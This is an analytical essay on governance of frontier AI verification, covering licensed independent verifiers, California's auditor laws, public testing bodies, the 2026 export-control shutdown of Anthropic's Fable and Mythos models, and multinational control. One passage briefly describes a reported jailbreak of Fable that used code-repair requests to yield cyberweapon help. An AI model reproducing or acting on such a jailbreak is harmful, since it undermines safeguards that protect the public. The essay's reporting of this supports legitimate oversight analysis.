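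An IVO would have much stronger rights than the evaluators OpenAI invited in November 2026. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that only the developer uses. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The public receives a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer must describe and justify any redactions, and the Under Secretary can review any that look too broad.

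The IVO cannot stop a model itself, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can challenge an order in court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

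These powers give one cabinet member, the Secretary, a lot of discretion. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who licenses the verifiers. The Secretary can issue an emergency order even if the Under Secretary disagrees, and can also decline to issue one, because a referral only requires the Secretary to consider it. A critique on the forum LessWrong makes a more basic complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If the licensing office has too few experts to judge applicants' plans, a licence will give little assurance about a verifier.

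The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, its methods have become obsolete, or it has lost its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had found the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This exception gives the IVO a strong reason to put its concerns in writing.

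A favourable assessment gives the developer very little beyond compliance with the law. The sponsors' summary lists no protection from lawsuits for developers. The IVO, however, would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including third-party auditing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In September, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote.

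### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing. Neither law requires a developer to have its models checked.

SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state designates auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by 1 January 2028 how it will designate IVOs and when it will suspend or remove them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misstatements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers' staff will help write the criteria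 for their own auditors.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues the developer, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is far less than Fathom first sought in an earlier version, which would have shielded certified developers from liability and had the attorney general accredit the certifiers. AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed, but it became law in this weaker form. The final law also omits a planned standards commission that was still in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it in July.

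AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the official digest, under which nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. The register will be public, and anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

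A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A purely voluntary exercise, such as Apollo's search for misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, might therefore fall outside the register.

The legislature also weakened the rule on auditors who go to work for their clients. An earlier version barred them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a much better salary at a frontier lab can apply once the report is finished. Moves in the other direction are still restricted. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a firm may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months.

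### What California's experts recommended in November

Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some of these deadlines forward by about a year and convened a group of experts. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the group's four members were Hadfield, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford, and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November.

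The group would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, against baseline standards that the state sets. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California would license the IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. State officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

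The group recommended that California consider having state officials, rather than developers, choose the auditor for each evaluation. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. METR works unpaid, so money is probably not the only source of the pressure. Assigning auditors would reduce it, because a developer could no longer punish a harsh auditor by choosing another. The group still expects AI companies to pay auditors' fees, however, and proposes a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

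None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. But the FRONTIER Act seems to forbid California from requiring developers to undergo audits. AB 1405 might survive the federal bill more easily, since its duties fall on auditors.

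### Hassabis's industry body

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, prefers a single organisation to a market of private verifiers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed on 14 July 2026 an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under federal supervision.

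Most of the money would come from the industry, and Hassabis says a lot would be needed to pay for top technical staff and computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He does not say who would appoint them, how many seats the companies would have, or who could dismiss a member. These omissions matter more than the comparison with FINRA, because independent experts would have much more control with a majority of the board than with two seats.

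The body would write the tests and would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to run those that concern national security. It would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It might revise its tests every three months.

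Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs "if deemed necessary". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) leads with this power, but Hassabis's essay mentions it in only one clause and doesn't say who would deem a slowdown necessary or whether a lab could refuse. If the labs dominated the board, the decision would rest with companies that lose money in a slowdown. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also raise antitrust problems, which Hassabis doesn't discuss. Formal federal authority might help with both problems.

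With only one body, developers could not choose a more lenient one. The industry as a whole could still influence the body, because it would provide most of the body's funding. The proposal also concentrates on tests shortly before release, which would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, explicitly covers internal use.

The table compares the five schemes. "Removes" means taking away a verifier's licence or place on a register.

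| Scheme | Who licenses | Who pays | Who removes | What passing earns the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government | Developers | Government | Compliance with a legal duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Developers hire the IVO; funding rules still to come | Under Secretary | Compliance, but no listed protection from lawsuits |
| SB 813 | California's Government Operations Agency | Developers may pay, but not according to the result | The same agency | Evidence a court may weigh |
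| AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors | Auditors pay a fee to register; clients normally pay for audits | The same agency | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis's body | Nobody: the body does the testing | Mostly the industry | Not stated | Eventually, access to the US market |

### Who sets the outcome and who sets only the method

Suppose a verifier tests whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. An official method could specify how long the testers have, what tools they give the model and what expertise they need. An official outcome would specify how much help is too much. If the government sets only the method, the verifier can follow it correctly and report a worrying result, and the developer can still decide that the result is acceptable.

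In mid-2026, Fathom compared several proposals for government oversight of private verifiers. In Fathom's own model, the government sets the outcome and the verifiers use their own methods. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 also has the government set safety outcomes, through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI set only the audit methodology and would let developers retain their own auditors. If an outside assessment found a model unacceptably risky, Anthropic would let the government block or deter its release, while OpenAI would give the government an advisory role.

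This is Fathom's reading of its rivals' plans, and it favours Fathom's own. OpenAI's interest in method has a sound technical basis, because the same model can perform very differently depending on the tools, memory and budget a tester gives it. An outcome standard without a decent method could give false reassurance. But a company that chooses its auditor and also decides what counts as safe enough keeps most of the control it had before. OpenAI may have changed its position since. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he had met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to support the bill's IVO provision, under which the law defines the outcome.

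The bill's definition is very loose, however, because it accepts safeguards if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two competent, honest verifiers could disagree about whether possible medical discoveries outweigh a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. In practice, much of the standard would therefore come from the plans that verifiers write and the Under Secretary approves. A developer could look for the verifier whose approved plan gave the most weight to benefits.

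### Lenient referees and compulsory insurance

The main objection to IVOs, according to an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, is that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives those organisations a financial reason to be lenient. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Researchers have run experiments on how far payment by the client biases auditors in other industries. But even if every AI verifier were honest, some could be stricter than others, and developers could choose the least strict.

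The essay's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay if a model caused harm and a court held the developer liable, so it would want to inspect the developer beforehand, charge more for riskier practices and refuse to cover the worst. A lenient insurer would lose its own capital, whereas a lenient verifier loses its licence at most, and only if the government notices. The immunity in the FRONTIER Act widens this difference, although a small non-profit could hardly afford to do the work without some immunity.

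Insurers might also invest in safety that no single developer would pay for. A post by the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner gains nothing from protecting them and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. Similarly, a company that insured most frontier labs would benefit from research that made all of them safer.

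But insurers may not be ready for the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that cannot see which models their clients run or whether the safeguards those clients claim to have exist. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had never developed a way to verify clients' security. An insurer with a few frontier labs as clients could demand to inspect each one, but it would have very few past losses to base a premium on and few clients to spread the risk across.

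A deeper limitation is that every policy caps its payout. If the cap is $10 billion, the insurer loses as much from a $10 billion disaster as from a $1 trillion one. It therefore has a good incentive to prevent moderate accidents but a weaker one to prevent worse disasters. It also has no financial reason to prevent harm that a court would never trace to its client.

Insurance and verification could work together. Fathom already counts access to insurance among the rewards for certification, and insurers lack the information that verifiers collect. If the insurer hired the verifier, the verifier would have a customer that wanted to know about any problems it found.

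### The replies of IVO supporters

Freedman accepts much of the objection. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. He sees licensing as the remedy. Fathom, which praised the FRONTIER Act, argued that it holds every verifier to one public standard and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice. A verifier that gained clients by being lenient would risk its whole business. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report regularly on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

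Supporters also argue that the arrangement is flexible. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to assess developers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers can then adopt better methods without waiting for Congress.

Revocation should deter a verifier from persistent carelessness about problems that come to light before they do much harm, such as a filter that fails in public within a week. It is much less likely to deter carelessness about rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong, and the first clear proof of its leniency might be the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. This power is a better safeguard because it can expose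 poor work before anyone is hurt, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to use it.

The threat to revoke a licence must also be believable. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field of evaluators is "not robust enough right now", and METR, one of its best-known members, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If only three organisations could do the work and one of them did it badly, an official might reasonably hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would leave the largest developers with two.

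Others would keep the verifiers but change how they are hired and paid. Anthropic's framework includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, and Siegel-Singh also wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool. Pooled funding alone would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient verifier, so it answers only part of the objection.

If the state assigned verifiers, as California's experts suggested considering, developers could no longer choose their own. But verifiers would then no longer compete for developers' business, and the state would have to judge their work well enough to send more of it to the better ones. That requires much of the expertise that private verifiers were meant to supply because government lacked it.

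## The view that a public authority should keep the register and do the checking

A government that understands frontier models well enough to license and discipline private verifiers could also test the models itself. Supporters of public control want a public authority to keep the list of developers and models, employ or appoint the testers, and judge the results.

Supporters of this view begin with legal power. An evaluator under contract sees only what the developer agrees to show, but a legislature can give a public authority the right to demand documents and test internal models, and can set penalties for companies that refuse. The authority also has no client to please, and if taxpayers fund it, it won't lose fees over a harsh report.

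Classified knowledge is harder for anyone but a government to supply. Judging whether a model can help build a weapon depends partly on knowledge of weapons design, much of which governments keep secret. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an American review agency that would borrow staff from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories and run its own classified computing facility. Test results can be sensitive too, since a report on how to get round a model's safeguards would help an attacker.

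Voters can also remove a government whose agency approved a dangerous model, but they have no say in who runs Accenture or METR. I would not put much weight on this, because elections also depend on many other issues, an agency that relies on secret evidence can show voters little of it, and a ministry in another country has no vote.

### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison of public and private auditors for AI. It covers nine audit regimes, eight American and one European, and records who develops the audit method in each, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

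They then scored each industry on seven conditions. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly they could harm outsiders, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are market concentration, public interest and the rarity of the skills an auditor needs. They based the scores on rough substitutes, such as the length of an industry's international standards or a specialist's salary. The table gives the average for each regime and the number of auditing staff its public body would have if the industry were as large as American generative AI was in 2024, about $25 billion.

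| What the regime audits | Average score (1 = low, 3 = high) | Public auditing staff, scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 600–900 |
| Medical-device software | 2.29 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | – |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 250–400 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | – |
| Risk of financial securities | 1.50 | Under 30 |
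| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | Hundreds (the paper's estimate) |

Public bodies do more of the auditing where a product is critical and a few firms dominate the market. In aviation, they are heavily involved at every stage. With radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors, partly because there are too many devices for officials to test.

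Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure for choosing an auditor:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. An auditor selected by the company is acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Otherwise the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided they don't need sensitive information.
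3. Choose the auditor whose independence and resources fit the first two answers.

For advanced AI, this procedure splits the work between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies should take part directly when testing for critical risks requires partial or full access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public oversight, can handle governance audits, most security audits and standardised tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The public team could include appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

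The FRONTIER Act would distribute the work differently, giving private verifiers much of what Stein and colleagues would keep closest to the state.

In several of the industries the paper covers, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies first learned from continuing access to companies, then wrote more standardised guidelines. Over time, private auditors took over some of the work. Private firms that learn most from inside access don't always share what they learn, and the paper cites oil companies' research on climate change as an example. This is a reason to start with public testing and hand over the routine parts to private auditors later. In AI, the order has mostly been the reverse, with developers inviting private evaluators in before most governments had any power to demand access.

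The evidence is weaker than the procedure suggests, as the paper acknowledges. The paper describes how the nine regimes are organised but does not measure whether they work. Aviation might rely on public inspectors for historical reasons, and might be just as safe without them. The paper also gives advanced AI a range of scores, from just above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity, so someone who thinks the risks are modest can follow the same procedure and end up with private auditors. The Hugging Face break-in makes the bottom of that range hard to defend, but it doesn't show how close to the top AI belongs.

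### Three registers

An authority has to know who is training which models before it can check any developer. New York, the European Union and China have each required developers to supply some of this information, though for different purposes.

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register from November 2026, and its other duties begin in January 2027. The EU AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on generative AI require filings for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

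| Register | What triggers entry | Who keeps it | Who sees it | What follows from refusal or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Being a large developer: annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The office, which also reports publicly each year | Civil penalties for refusal |
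| EU AI Act | A model with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations; notice is due within two weeks | European Commission | The Commission sees the notification; the public sees a list of models | The Commission can list the model itself and fine the company; removal ends the extra duties |
| China's filing system | Offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices | Officials see the full file; the public sees a list of services | Officials can order the service suspended, and can revoke a filing obtained with false information |

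A company would welcome removal from the European list, because its model would no longer face the stricter duties. In China, a company must be listed before it can serve the public, so the filing works much like a licence. New York lists companies rather than individual models, so officials know whom to call after an accident but not which models are running. California will register auditors under AB 1405, rather than companies or models.

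The European duty applies earliest in a model's life. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The Commission can also add an unreported model if it finds out about it.

A register can serve purposes other than safety, as China's does. Companies there must assess their services before filing, and the 2023 rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so the same office checks for both dangerous and politically unwelcome output. Other governments could add their own conditions to a register.

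### What public bodies can do now

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of any public body outside China. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

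The Commission therefore has, at least on paper, the powers over access and action that invited evaluators lack, but its reach depends on the European market. A model that a company uses only for its own research in California falls largely outside the Act, even though some of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 began in that kind of use.

Britain and the United States have testing bodies without comparable powers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and has no statutory right of access to models. The American body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Rasser reports that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The companies could end those agreements.

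Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, which requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. No developer has completed one yet, so it is too early to say how much officials will learn from them.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept federal testing voluntary. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), agencies had until 1 August to design a framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

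The order also disclaims any authority to create a licensing or permit system for models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence.

### How Washington took two models offline

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards for the general public, and Mythos went to a limited group of users with some safeguards lifted.

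At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

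Commerce eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July.

#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

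American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, this rule is hard to apply to someone who uses a model, because the user never receives the technology. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau wrote that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

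Commerce could answer that a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them, so access eventually amounts to release. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. One provision that Commerce cited also seems oddly chosen. It covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and Commerce did not explain in its letter what such a use of Fable would be.

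In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he thought it at least plausible that the government had the authority, since some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

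#### The evidence

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws Fable found this way were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same.

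David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a much more alarming account, which Rozenshtein summarises. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused.

CNN learned that the partner was Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells its own AI, so its motives are not easy to judge.

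Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, denied at a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the government had assessed the risk itself. When members asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says the government also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. An outsider can't tell from this whether CAISI found something new in June, confirmed Amazon's finding, or had little to do with the decision. Even a short published summary of CAISI's assessment would have helped.

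#### Who could contest it

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Neither the company nor the government had to win an argument about the evidence in front of anyone independent. Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application gets.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations, the names of the evaluators and the criteria for restoring access, and whether other models with the same capability were still on sale. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked for the restrictions to end, according to a wire report in the Miami Herald, but neither group could compel an answer on its own.

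One customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to set the order aside. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that lost competitive ground "cannot be regained after the fact". Commerce lifted the controls a week later. So an outsider could contest the order by filing a lawsuit, but the private talks produced a result sooner.

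Those talks also settled the terms. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's closing letter recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Maldonado (2026) objects in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the government published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied it, so another developer could not learn from the episode what to avoid.

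Developers did learn that cooperation was not entirely optional. During the shutdown, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, but said this should not become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order.

Supporters of public control can fairly say that they want a different system from this one. CAISI could test the model but had no authority over it, and Commerce had found an authority it could use without publishing a test. Rasser wants Congress to create an evaluator and a narrow emergency power, with written findings, time limits and court review. Anthropic likewise wants any decision to block a model to follow a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts.

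The FRONTIER Act would make provisional orders expire after 45 days, but that limit alone would not have brought Fable back any sooner. Rasser proposes that the agency check an emergency claim within 72 hours and then choose a proportionate remedy, which for a narrow jailbreak might be a patch and closer monitoring. Under that deadline, the agency would have tested the main factual dispute, whether Fable could do anything that GPT-5.5 could not, by the middle of the following week.

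### Thin staff, political direction and foreign distrust

According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, which he puts at around a tenth of what the British institute spends. Stein and colleagues estimate that the United States would need hundreds of public auditors, and that a single threat might occupy up to a dozen of them. If all of CAISI's staff were auditors, it could examine two or three threats at a time.

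The estimate of hundreds is crude. Nuclear cybersecurity has only 40 public auditors, and Stein and colleagues reach the figure of 1,250 or more by scaling a small industry up to the size of AI. But even their lowest figure for a high-criticality industry is more than three times the size of CAISI's staff.

More money could fix part of this. Rasser cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped CAISI, about the price of one fighter jet. Hiring is harder because frontier labs pay high salaries. Rasser suggests exemptions from normal civil-service pay, and Stein and colleagues suggest a standing pool of accredited outside experts. Such a pool would bring back some of the conflicts of interest that public control was supposed to remove, since the experts may also want work from developers.

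Anthropic's case gives plenty of support to the worry about political direction. In late February and early March 2026, after the company sought limits on military uses of Claude, the president and the Secretary of War designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying those actions "slim". Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls that followed in June. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, and officials may have had good reasons to worry about the jailbreak. But an evaluator is badly placed to reassure anyone about political direction if the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its head.

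Rasser agrees that CAISI is too exposed to politics as it stands, so he wants to protect it by statute. He would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it through Congress rather than industry fees, and require it to publish unclassified findings. He also points out that refusing to create an agency doesn't keep politics out, because the June order happened without one.

I find that reply partly persuasive. The government has already shown that it can take a model offline, so the choice is whether it must explain itself when it does. But fixed terms protect a director only if the courts enforce them, and a determined administration could still ignore an agency's findings or use export law again. Congress would have to rule out that use of export law as well as create a new procedure for taking models offline.

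Foreign users have a different complaint. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable when it became unavailable. The UK AI Security Institute also lost access to models it was testing. Maldonado concludes that governments abroad now see American AI as something Washington can cut off without warning. She thinks this helps Chinese developers who publish their models' weights, because American officials can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

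Rasser proposes a process that allies can predict, followed by mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' security evaluations. Allies would see more of the American models they already depend on, and their companies would avoid repeating the same tests in every country. But the proposal would not give the British or any other allied government a say in whether the US government switches a model off.

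## The view that several states should hold control jointly

A better-staffed American agency with fairer procedures might have handled the Fable shutdown better, but it would still have answered only to Americans. Supporters of joint control therefore want several governments to run, or at least direct, the bodies that check frontier models. Some would have states build and own a model together. Others would leave the models with companies and have an international agency check how well each country regulates them.

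### Why one government's checks may not be enough

A foreign government has reasons to distrust even a competent national testing body. The body might go easy on its own country's companies. It might also keep the flaws it finds secret, since a flaw that lets an attacker into a hospital's computers is useful to an intelligence service. In the example of the three ministries, country A's institute could do either, and countries B and C would struggle to notice. If all three ran and staffed the institute, they would at least see the same evidence.

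A model built in one country can also do harm in another. *The Straits Times*' "Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says" reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Neither American nor Chinese law can make a developer in the other country submit to an audit. So a government that fully trusts its own institute may still want some say over models built elsewhere.

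The remaining argument is that a government with sole control of a very capable model could use it to attack other countries' computer systems, or to watch and control its own citizens. Secrecy would make this worse. During the Second World War only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, so even within a democracy very few people could have objected to it. A rival that feared falling permanently behind might also attack the data centres before the model was finished.

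This last argument is weaker for someone who expects AI to spread gradually, with several countries always close to the lead, because they have less to fear from any one country. The arguments about trust and cross-border harm already apply to the models of 2026, but they support joint checking more than joint ownership. Countries B and C need to see the evidence and influence what happens next, and they could do both without building a model.

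### A model that several states own

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue for building one. The 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several people from Oxford's AI governance initiative. They address "bridge powers", countries that have substantial talent, data and computing power but are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

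They argue that such countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese models, they have to accept the supplier's terms, and the supplier may copy their data, withhold the best versions or cut them off. Without those models, they may fall behind economically and militarily. The memo appeared seven months before the Fable shutdown, so its warning about a cut-off looks well judged.

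They propose that countries pool their resources. Training a frontier model costs the same however many people later use it, so a group of countries can share an expense that none could afford alone. They project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster about $21 billion. They caution that these figures are unreliable, and cite other forecasts that a cluster will cost hundreds of billions by then. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of those researchers have left their home countries, and the project would have to persuade them to return.

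Member states would oversee the project, and an appointed leadership would run it day to day so that members wouldn't have to negotiate every decision. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive licences to use the models. The proposal draws on the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

This would be a shared model in the strict sense, with several owners. But Abecassis and colleagues name no outside body to check it, and they don't say who could stop a training run or withdraw a finished model. Unless the founders settled these questions separately, the members would decide for themselves which evaluators to admit, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. A ministry in a country outside the partnership would depend as much on the owners' goodwill as it does with an American model.

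The authors think members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. This makes a cut-off less likely but does little for safety, because co-owners who have spent billions to catch up with the United States might all prefer a lenient test.

The US government would also keep some control over a project meant to be independent of it. According to the memo's notes, the project would in practice need American-produced chips for its computing power, and the plan assumes continued access to them.

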